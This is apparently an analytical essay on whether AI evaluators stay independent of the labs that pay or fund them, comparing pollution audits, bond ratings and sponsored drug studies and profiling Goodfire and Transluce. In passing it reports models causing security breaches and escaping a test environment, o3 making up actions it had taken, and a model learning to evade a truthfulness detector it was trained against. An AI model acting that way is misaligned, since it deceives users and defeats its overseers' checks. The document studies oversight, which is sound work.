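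They also doubt that the parts would work alone. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, a plant can choose a lenient one. If the fee rises but nobody checks the audits, the auditor can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If audits are checked but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win the next contract. And if an auditor is assigned but the fee does not cover the laboratory work, the auditor has little reason to do it.

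The data contain some hints about the effects of the separate parts of the treatment. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but did not jump at control plants. During a surprise round of checks near the end, auditors who had recently had a client plant checked reported more accurately at control plants, though not at treatment plants, presumably because they realized that control plants could now be checked too. Control plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the prospect of a check may help even under that arrangement. Neither comparison was randomized, and Duflo and colleagues call the evidence on checks tentative.

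They can, however, rule out the possibility that the new terms simply attracted more honest firms. Nine audit firms worked in both groups in the first year and 15 in the second. In comparisons within these firms, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when it came from a plant in the treatment group.

Some proposals for AI would pool the fees labs pay evaluators or assign evaluators to labs. The Gujarat results only partly support these proposals, because the experiment also used repeat measurements to check auditors' readings, and neither step includes such checks.

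### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A change at the rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. S&P and its rival Moody's rate bonds, which are tradable loans, by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the borrowers, or issuers. S&P did the same in July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

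Jiang and colleagues report that ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category while the rest stayed the same. The increase cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had merely revised its methods in 1974, the increase would probably have been more even across bonds.

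Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict when investors paid. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes research finding that investor-paid ratings favored the positions of the investors who paid for them, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated shareholders. Donors who own shares in a lab could put similar pressure on an AI evaluator.

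The think tank PPI defends charging issuers for ratings, arguing that this gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that lower-rated securities defaulted more often even in the 2008–2009 crisis. That is evidence that the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order, but the order would be the same if an agency had rated everything one category too high. An AI evaluator could likewise rank models correctly by how dangerous they are and still put one on the wrong side of a safety threshold.

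### Drug and device studies

Medicine has far more data, though none from an experiment. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with those that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions.

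Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment), so careless methods do not explain the gap. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways the reviewers said sponsors can influence a study, including how researchers frame the question, which results they publish and how they word the conclusion. Part of the gap may also arise because companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of products they already expect to work, so the ratio of 1.27 probably overstates the effect of sponsorship on a given study.

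The wording of conclusions is more informative, because readers can compare it with the same study's results. Cochrane's reviewers found that results and conclusions were 17% less likely to agree in sponsored studies. A separate Cochrane review looked at systematic reviews, which gather and assess earlier studies. Reviews with financial conflicts of interest were about twice as likely to favour the treatment in their conclusions (a ratio of 1.98, with a confidence interval of 1.26 to 3.11). The two studies that compared the results of reviews with and without such conflicts found no evident difference.

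An AI evaluator could report every test score accurately and still go easy on the lab in the summary, which is all that most officials and journalists read. Interpretability leaves more room for such leniency than most testing does, because researchers have to decide what a pattern of activations means before they can report anything. Reviewers using a checklist of sound methods would probably not catch it.

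### Bias that auditors do not notice

DeAngelo's inequality describes an auditor who knows the truth and calculates whether to keep quiet. Some psychologists think this is the less common case. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

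Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hires them, using 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which a company's accounting was debatable and decided whether to approve it. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that an outside investor had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. If the role had no effect, a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time.

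No money was at stake, and the auditors never met a client. They also had unusual reasons to be careful. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its conviction, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

A second experiment tested whether people could set such a bias aside when offered money to do so. Groups of four volunteers negotiated the sale of a fictional company, with a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value. A panel of professors had valued it at $14 million, and agents earned a bonus if their estimates came close to that figure. The sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below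 the professors' valuation.

Moore and colleagues paid some agents a flat fee, others according to the client's result, and a third group partly through the prospect of more business from the client. The agents' private estimates did not differ significantly between the three pay schemes. Agents on a flat fee favoured their clients even though they gained nothing by it. With only 56 agents across the three schemes, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. Still, it suggests that a flat fee does not remove the bias.

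In a third experiment, all the agents received a flat fee, and some spent a few minutes getting to know their clients. Getting acquainted had no measurable effect. Agents who never met their clients were somewhat less biased than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore offers at most weak support for the worry that evaluators who work in a lab's offices will come to share its point of view.

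These results are uncomfortable for honest evaluators, because sincerity does not protect them from a bias they cannot detect. Heavier penalties may not help much either, since they deter only people who know they are distorting a finding. An evaluator that takes no money could still favour a lab if it sees the lab as its client. It may therefore matter who commissions the work, and whether someone with no relationship to the lab also judges the evidence.

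The laboratory experiments probably exaggerate the problem for a pure auditor. Their participants had to argue for one side before they were asked to be neutral, and nobody asks an evaluator to argue for a lab. The participants also faced no lawsuits and had no professional reputation to lose. An organization that helps a lab fix its models, or sells it products, and then assesses it comes closer to being both advocate and neutral judge.

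Gujarat's auditors seem to have had a different problem, since a firm that reports readings it never took knows they are false. Such firms responded to new incentives. AI evaluators are unlikely to invent test results, but they make many judgement calls, such as which failures to count as serious and how much weight to give a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The experiments by Moore and colleagues are probably a better guide to those decisions than the Gujarat experiment.

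Disclosure, the remedy that AI evaluators use most readily, may not correct this kind of bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosing a conflict can make advice more biased, partly because advisers then feel morally licensed to give biased advice (abstract reproduced in Decision Science News). Outsiders still need disclosure to learn that a tie exists, but it may not make the tie harmless.

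### Studies of AI evaluations and research

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the findings of AI evaluations by who paid for them. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take money from the companies they evaluate. They explain that the effects of independence are hard to study because one would need to know what the same evaluator would have reported under another arrangement. To address this, they simulate labs, evaluators, customers, funders and regulators on a computer. So far they have used the simulation to compare public tests with secret ones, but not to compare sources of funding.

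Research on funding has mostly measured influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, identifying funders from the acknowledgements. Companies funded about 10% of the papers published from 2018 to 2022. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These figures do not show whether the findings favoured the funder. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, but did not determine how these conflicts affected the research.

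Other work compares results by who reported them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test had results from only one party. In 181 groups of results, several organizations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. They do not say whether developers' scores were higher, and differences in how the organizations ran the tests could explain much of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2024 source for the claim that outside evaluations often produce substantially lower scores than developers report. But a developer testing its own model is in a different position from an outsider it pays.

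A developer's scores can be too high without any dishonesty. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Most reported scores were higher than the same model's median score across a range of plausible instructions. A developer may have published the score from the instruction that worked best during development. An evaluator who wants a lab's model to do well, or badly, can also choose the instruction that favors that result.

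*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts only one funding dispute in detail, and it concerns access and secrecy. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Outsiders could not weigh OpenAI's tie to the test while it was secret, but the episode does not establish that the tie changed the score.

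The bond-rating study suggests a better test. When an evaluator starts or stops taking a lab's money, researchers could compare its findings before and after with those of an evaluator whose funding did not change, on the same models. There may be too few cases to do this now. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models included any third-party evaluation. Closed models are even harder for two evaluators to examine independently.

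### What carries over to AI evaluators

In four different fields, professionals reached findings more favorable to whoever paid them, or whoever they imagined was paying. AI evaluators are unlikely to be exempt, but the size of the effect is harder to guess. Gujarat's market, where auditors made up readings for a fee lower than the cost of taking them, is probably the wrong comparison. S&P's raters and Andersen's former auditors were established professionals, like the people who evaluate AI, and their findings shifted by a fifth of a category and eight percentage points, respectively. A bias of that size could decide a close call about whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, and labs base release decisions on such calls. It would not hide a glaring danger.

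The market for AI audits has far fewer buyers and sellers than Gujarat's had. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked for hundreds of plants, and more firms volunteered for the treatment group than it needed. There are only a handful of AI labs and perhaps a few organizations able to examine a model's internals, so random assignment would often produce the same evaluator, or one that lacks the skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's books, which would also suit AI labs. Changing who pays the auditor doesn't help if the audited party can avoid the audit. In each year of the experiment, about 30% of the plants submitted no audit report, although the regulator could close them for it.

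The biggest obstacle is that AI evaluation has no settled measure of the truth. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney's emissions to see whether the auditor had lied, but no instrument shows whether a model would deceive its users next year. Even routine tests are imprecise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined tests in which one language model grades another's answers and found that the typical reported improvement is about the size of the measurement error. Paying AI evaluators for accuracy might therefore reward them for agreeing with whoever checks their work. A second team could still rerun the tests, confirm that the evaluator reported all of them, and read the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions, though it would need the lab's permission if the model is closed.

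Reputation should protect AI evaluators better than it protected Gujarat's auditors, whose reports went only to the plant and the regulator. Evaluators of frontier models publish under their own names, and rivals and journalists read their work. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with few firms, but add that recent American history suggests it is not enough without regulatory oversight. S&P also had a strong reputation to protect in 1974, yet it still raised its ratings where the fees were likely to be larger.

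## Goodfire: a stake held by Anthropic, an approach from OpenAI and work inside OpenAI

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that sells tools for examining and changing the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic has owned a small part of it since 2025. In 2026 OpenAI explored buying all of Goodfire for more than $5 billion, then named it one of four outside organizations that would assess its models from inside OpenAI. The rules for financial auditors would forbid Anthropic's stake if Goodfire audited Anthropic. But the stake is small, and Goodfire probably has much more to gain or lose from its relationship with OpenAI.

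### What Goodfire sells

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. Ho and Balsam came from a recruiting company, and McGrath had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. According to Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, Ho had argued six months earlier that AI safety needed more businesses because "for-profit organizations could potentially scale far more quickly than a non-profit".

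Goodfire's first platform, Ember, used sparse autoencoders, which are separate neural networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The nonzero numbers, which researchers call features, often correspond to recognizable concepts, such as sarcasm or a request for code. Ember's users could search for a feature and turn it up or down. In one demonstration, Goodfire turned down the features for celebrities, and the model could then describe Brad Pitt only in vague terms such as "a very interesting character". Goodfire's tools can therefore change a model as well as read it, which matters for Goodfire's independence if it later assesses a model it helped change.

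*Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) describes Goodfire as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI have the same legal form, so the form is weak evidence of how Goodfire would handle a conflict of interest.

### Funding from 2024 to 2026

Goodfire has announced three rounds of investment, totalling $207 million.

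| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors that Goodfire named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures, Bluebirds Capital |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing, South Park Commons |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Juniper Ventures, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Menlo, Lightspeed, South Park Commons, Wing, Eric Schmidt |

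Goodfire was linked to Anthropic before Anthropic owned any of its shares. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, made its seed investment in Goodfire through the Anthology Fund, which it leads jointly with Anthropic to back young AI companies. Menlo partner Deedy Das writes in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) that Goodfire was the first company to move from the fund to a full Series A. Das joined Goodfire's board.

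Anthropic joined that round with its first direct investment in another company. It reportedly put in about $1 million, though neither Goodfire nor Menlo gave Anthropic's amount when they announced the round. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called research into the mechanisms of AI models "among the best bets" for making them understandable and steerable. Goodfire said it would work more closely with frontier developers.

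The Series B valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire thanked nine named investors "and others", and Anthropic was not among the nine. Anthropic may have declined to invest again or may have been one of the others. A shareholder that sits out a round keeps its existing shares, and in November 2026 the technology news site The Information still described Goodfire as backed by Anthropic.

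### The size of Anthropic's stake

If Anthropic invested $1 million, it supplied 2% of the $50 million Series A. Its share of the company depends on Goodfire's valuation in April 2025, which Goodfire did not announce. Series A investors often buy about a fifth of a company. If they did so here, Goodfire was valued at $250 million and Anthropic bought 0.4% of it.

The Series B then reduced every existing shareholder's percentage. If the $1.25 billion valuation includes the new money, the new shares made up 12% of the company, and Anthropic's share fell to 0.4% × 0.88, or about 0.35%. Anthropic would receive about $17.6 million if Goodfire were sold for $5 billion.

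The answer varies with the assumed valuation, though not enough to change the picture:

| Assumed Series A valuation | Anthropic's share after the Series A | After the Series B | Worth in a $5 billion sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 0.67% | 0.59% | $29 million |
| $250 million | 0.40% | 0.35% | $18 million |
| $500 million | 0.20% | 0.18% | $9 million |

These estimates leave out any shares that Goodfire has since issued to employees and any special rights attached to investors' shares. If Anthropic invested $5 million rather than the reported amount, the middle estimate rises to $88 million.

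Such sums are small for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* notes that Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion a month before Goodfire's Series A, partly for its own interpretability research. Anthropic would hardly change its plans to protect a stake worth half a percent of that round.

The stake also gives Anthropic little power over Goodfire. At 0.35%, it is too small to outvote other shareholders, and the board seat went to Menlo. Anthropic's name may have helped Goodfire more than its money did in 2025, when Goodfire was less than a year old and an endorsement from Amodei could help persuade other investors. By 2026 Goodfire could raise three times as much without mentioning Anthropic, so it presumably no longer needed the endorsement.

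Goodfire owns no part of Anthropic, so its shares would not gain value if a damning report hurt OpenAI and helped Anthropic. Critics have worried that a company partly owned by Anthropic would be too harsh on OpenAI. But Anthropic would have to reward Goodfire for that in some other way, such as with a contract or access to Claude, and it could do so without owning any shares.

### Investors who also own part of Anthropic

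Several of Goodfire's other backers have much larger interests in Anthropic. Menlo has been one of Anthropic's main venture investors since 2024, and Lightspeed led Anthropic's $3.5 billion round in March 2025. Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, have also invested in Anthropic. The lead investors in Goodfire's first two rounds therefore both had money in a lab that Goodfire might one day assess.

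An indirect tie of this kind can be stronger than the direct one. If a venture firm held $5 billion of shares in a lab and $250 million of shares in an evaluator, a critical report that lowered the lab's value by 1% would cost the firm $50 million, a fifth of its stake in the evaluator. The figures are invented, but any investor with far more money in the lab than in the evaluator would have reason to prefer a gentle report on the lab, even if a tough one would improve the evaluator's reputation. If the evaluator assessed a rival lab, the same investor might benefit from a tough report.

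Investors rarely see or edit technical reports before publication. A director such as Das helps choose and supervise the chief executive, and approves budgets and large deals. While on the board, he also owes Goodfire a legal duty. Menlo's influence would therefore be more likely to affect which customers Goodfire pursues than how it interprets a model's activations. Still, a director could learn something about OpenAI's models from Goodfire's work there, and OpenAI has an interest in keeping such information from a major investor in Anthropic.

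### OpenAI's approach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was trying to understand why its models had caused security breaches, including the attack on Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during this period, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. It makes sense that OpenAI would turn to an interpretability company then. A record of a model's actions can show how it got out of a test environment, but explaining why it tried may require examining its activations.

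The talks covered "a possible acquisition or partnership", according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. According to Menlo Ventures, Cammarata started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic.

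*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable some other way. "More valuable" could mean that Goodfire's owners expected to make more money by waiting, or that they thought an outside company could do more for AI safety than a department of OpenAI. Mowshowitz does not say which. Both motives may have played a part, since a company that serves the whole industry could earn more and do more good than one that serves a single lab.

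The refusal is some evidence of independence. A $5 billion sale would have given a shareholder with 1% of Goodfire $50 million for shares worth $12.5 million at February's valuation. Many young companies would have sold. But Menlo had a conflict of interest over the sale too, because the buyer was Anthropic's main rival, so the refusal was not necessarily just a choice of independence over money.

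### The pull of a sale, large customers and access

A refused offer can still affect an assessment if the bidder might come back. A sale at $5 billion would give Goodfire's shareholders $3.75 billion more than the February valuation. If an embarrassing report made such a sale one percentage point less likely, their expected loss would be $37.5 million, about twice what Anthropic's stake would fetch.

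That calculation probably overstates the influence of this offer. Goodfire is likely to be worth more now than in February, and if its owners think it is worth more than $5 billion on its own, they lose nothing when OpenAI's interest fades. The broader concern is that a reputation for embarrassing the labs it works in could put off several other natural buyers, since Goodfire's investors will eventually want to sell their shares.

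Under Rule 2-01, a large accounting firm must remove from a client's audit anyone who is negotiating for a job with that client. Talks about buying a company are job negotiations for everyone in it, so nobody would be left to take over the assessment. Goodfire could reassure outsiders by promising not to sell itself to a lab until, say, two years after reporting on it.

Large customers matter too. In 2025, Goodfire charged up to $1.90 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for Ember and limited each organization to 50,000 tokens a minute, according to Contrary Research. A customer that hit the limit every minute for a year would have used about 26 billion tokens and paid up to roughly $50,000. Goodfire would have needed a thousand such customers to earn $50 million a year, so investors who valued it at $1.25 billion must have been counting on much larger deals. Some of these could come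 from medicine and biology, where Goodfire works with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, or from big technology companies such as Microsoft. But frontier labs have the most expensive training runs to debug and plenty of money to spend on it.

Access to a lab's training runs is harder for Goodfire to replace than money. In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it was starting to put more effort into training, where it wants to show developers what a model is learning while they can still correct it. It can develop these methods on open models such as Olmo, but it needs access to a lab's training runs to show that they work on the most capable models. OpenAI offered that access in November.

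### The work at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, the day news of the talks broke, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would carry out assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says all four are there to "independently evaluate model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

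OpenAI's more detailed description of Goodfire's role, which Mowshowitz reproduces, gives a different impression. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its platform to analyse the models' internals. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the work progresses.

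Labs save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Goodfire could feed the same prompts to each checkpoint, record the activations, and look for features that grow stronger over time. If a feature linked to deceiving the user became much more active between two checkpoints, Goodfire could search the training data from that period for the examples responsible, and OpenAI could remove them and train again. Goodfire has already done something similar with Olmo. According to Ai2, Goodfire also predicted changes in behaviour and tested targeted fixes that preserved the model's broader gains in capability.

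The other three organizations' tasks are easier to recognize as audits. Apollo Research, for example, will examine specific claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and will publish its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent insights "to the company and to the public". OpenAI has not given Goodfire a comparable claim to confirm or reject, so Goodfire could do excellent work without telling outsiders whether a particular model is safe.

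OpenAI does not mention payment in its description of the work. If OpenAI pays, Goodfire has a financial incentive to keep the work. Even without payment, Goodfire gets to try its methods on some of the most advanced models in the world, improve its product and impress future customers.

### Contract work or independent assessment

Mowshowitz says the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", but he is glad either way that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Tomek Korbak argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the access of employees "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI later fired him. He was criticizing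 the whole programme, but Goodfire's task fits his description of a hired specialist particularly well.

It also resembles Goodfire's ordinary business. Goodfire says it uses its platform for its own research and also deploys it with customers, "collaborating in a shared environment". It seeks partners building "high-stakes or frontier systems". OpenAI would be an unusually important partner, but the work would be much the same.

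The case for calling Goodfire independent is that it belongs to no single lab and can work for several. According to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a summary of an interview with Ho, independent research across labs speeds up progress. An outside company can notice that two labs have the same problem, while a lab's own team mostly sees its own models. Contrary Research reports that several frontier developers already used Ember in their internal evaluations in 2025. A company with many customers also depends less on any one of them, which is the usual economic argument for trusting large accounting firms.

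That argument is weaker when there are only a handful of labs. If four labs each supplied a quarter of Goodfire's income, losing one would seriously harm the company. Having several labs as customers would help Goodfire resist a demand from only one of them, such as keeping quiet about a flaw in that lab's model, but not pressure over something all the labs dislike. An evaluator that published embarrassing findings about OpenAI might find Anthropic and Google DeepMind more cautious about giving it access. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency was good for an auditor's business.

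The two descriptions are compatible, because a contractor can be independent of its customer in many respects. For this job, "contract work" seems the better description, mainly because OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience. They need accurate findings to fix their models, so Goodfire has good reason to be candid with them and less reason to be candid with everyone else. Goodfire might tell OpenAI exactly how a training run taught a model to deceive, then publish only a general lesson about detecting deception. Everything it published could be true, and readers would still not know how serious the problem at OpenAI had been.

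### Applying the independence tests

The six tests drawn from financial auditing give different results for OpenAI, where Goodfire now works, and for Anthropic, which Goodfire has not announced plans to audit.

| Test | Goodfire's work at OpenAI | A possible audit of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI explored a purchase; several Goodfire investors own part of its rival | Anthropic owns shares in Goodfire, and several other Goodfire investors own part of Anthropic |
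| Payment | OpenAI chose Goodfire; any fee is undisclosed | Would depend on the contract |
| Other work | Goodfire helps to improve the models it examines | Would depend on whether Anthropic uses Goodfire's tools |
| People | Goodfire employs former OpenAI staff | One Goodfire researcher used to work with an Anthropic co-founder |
| Future access | OpenAI decides | Anthropic decides |
| Inspection | Goodfire will publish some findings, but outsiders cannot examine the models | Outsiders could not examine the models either |

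A Goodfire audit of Anthropic would fail Rule 2-01 however small Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is. That is harsh for such a small holding, but a ban on all stakes is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate an unpublished valuation to decide whether a stake is large enough to matter.

The same clause would let Goodfire audit OpenAI, because the talks reportedly ended without an agreement and Anthropic would not be the client. But Goodfire would still have to meet the rule's general standard, and many reasonable investors would hesitate to trust an auditor that had recently discussed a multibillion-dollar sale to the company it was auditing.

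Staff ties look less serious. Cammarata had left OpenAI by August 2024, when Deng described him as a former OpenAI researcher, so Rule 2-01's restriction on former client staff would not bar him from examining models that OpenAI trained in 2026. Goodfire is also linked to Apollo Research, another of the four assessors. Lee Sharkey, a Goodfire researcher, co-founded Apollo, which was an early user of Ember. The link matters mainly if OpenAI cites agreement between the two as confirmation from unconnected organizations.

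Self-review is the most serious problem with treating the work at OpenAI as an audit, since Goodfire would partly be reviewing its own advice. Interpretability adds a complication that accountants do not face. Goodfire says it used interpretability in training to halve the rate at which a language model made things up. One way to do this is to build a detector that reads the model's activations, and reward the model when the detector finds nothing wrong. The model may then become more truthful, or it may learn to make things up in ways the detector misses, in which case the detector would wrongly indicate that the model was truthful.

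If OpenAI trains a model against Goodfire's detectors, someone else should therefore test that model with different methods. Goodfire could also keep some detectors out of training and use them only for assessment. Both precautions are reasonable even if no one doubts Goodfire's honesty.

Goodfire does not claim to be an auditor. At its launch it promised tools that help developers "understand, edit, and debug AI models". It describes its staff as researchers, engineers and builders, and its goal as AI that people can understand, debug and shape like software. In 2026 it wrote that "at our roots, we are a research lab", and that its customers want to design, edit and debug models reliably. These are all services to model developers. Some of Goodfire's backers and observers also see a market in regulation. Contrary Research, for instance, suggests that governments wanting auditable AI could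 use Goodfire's platform, though Goodfire would then be supplying tools for an audit rather than giving the audit opinion.

OpenAI listed Goodfire's work as independent assessment, alongside organizations that plan to report on specific safety questions. If OpenAI, a regulator or a journalist counts three audits and a debugging project as four independent audits, the public will overestimate how much scrutiny OpenAI has received, even if everything Goodfire publishes is accurate. OpenAI could avoid this by listing Goodfire as a research partner and disclosing whether it pays Goodfire.

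Auditors may eventually need Goodfire's methods. Goodfire could then license its platform to them and leave the conclusions to people with no stake in a lab. If it wanted to audit labs itself, it would have to stop repairing the models it audits. Anthropic could sell its shares in Goodfire with a negligible effect on its own finances, but replacing Menlo, Lightspeed and the other investors who own part of both companies would be much harder.

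## Transluce, FAR.AI and Decode Research: nonprofits that disclose or limit money from labs

A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so a lab cannot own part of one the way Anthropic owns part of Goodfire. But nonprofits need donors, and many of the people who want to fund AI safety are lab employees. Transluce accepts gifts from lab employees and discloses what share of its revenue they make up. FAR.AI limits how much it takes from the labs themselves. Decode Research, which runs the interpretability website Neuronpedia, has repeatedly worked with Anthropic and received support from it, but neither has disclosed the amount.

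### Transluce's policy, clause by clause

Transluce launched in October 2024 under Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety group at UC Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, who came from MIT. It builds software that describes in plain language what individual neurons in a model respond to, and it has trained models to put activations into words. Transluce says on its fundraising page that it tested OpenAI's o3 before release and found that the model persistently made up actions it had supposedly taken for users.

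Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on November 3, 2026, begins by barring the organization from accepting money that would give a funder control over its outputs or put an area of research off limits. This rules out explicit conditions, but a donor who attaches none can still stop giving after an unwelcome report without breaking the rule.

The next clause allows Transluce to take money from AI developers and their employees, even as payment for evaluations or products, if it publishes the proportions each year. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. None came from the companies themselves. If a lab pays for an evaluation, Transluce must disclose the payment and require the lab to disclose it too, including when the lab uses the results to satisfy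 a regulator or its own internal rules. Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November.

Transluce may also accept compute credits, provided it discloses them in the research that used them. These credits probably do not count toward the yearly percentages, because Transluce defines funding as "monetary donations or revenue". Transluce takes no payment for its current work at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the cost of compute. Someone who checked only the yearly figures might therefore conclude that OpenAI had contributed nothing.

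The rules on people apply to staff, board members and some contractors, who must report potential conflicts before they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant for the public. At a minimum, anyone who works for a developer or has a "significant financial interest" in it must recuse themselves from carrying out evaluations of its systems. Interests held through a spouse or dependant count. This standard is looser than Rule 2-01, under which a single share disqualifies an auditor, and Transluce does not define "significant". It does define "direct equity", roughly as shares held outside a diversified fund, but never uses the term in a rule. Recusal is mandatory only for people who carry out evaluations, so a board member who oversees one and holds shares in the lab would have to report them but might not have to step aside. Transluce would decide case by case whether to recuse someone who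 has just left the lab or is discussing a job there.

When Transluce publishes findings about a model, it discloses whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either. Including competitors is useful because Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI, took more than five times as much from Anthropic's employees in 2025 as from OpenAI's. A reader might therefore worry more about undue harshness than about leniency.

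Transluce as an organization holds no equity in AI developers or other assets directly tied to their value. A donor could still donate shares, but Transluce would have to sell them immediately.

### What an unrestricted gift puts at risk

Once Transluce has received a donation, the donor cannot direct the money to a preferred project or demand it back over a report. Transluce can spend it on studies the donor would never have chosen.

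Future donations are less certain. Transluce has set a one-year fundraising target of $11 million. On a budget of that size, Anthropic's employees would give about $3.5 million if their share stayed the same as in 2025. If they withheld a quarter of that money because of a damaging report on Claude, Transluce would lose $880,000, or 8% of its budget. It could survive that loss, but might have to lay someone off.

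The risk depends heavily on the number of donors, which the policy does not require Transluce to disclose. Forty people giving similar amounts are unlikely to all stop at once. If one person gave most of the 32%, displeasing that person would be as risky as displeasing a large client. Outsiders would learn more from the number of donors and the size of the largest gift than from the percentage.

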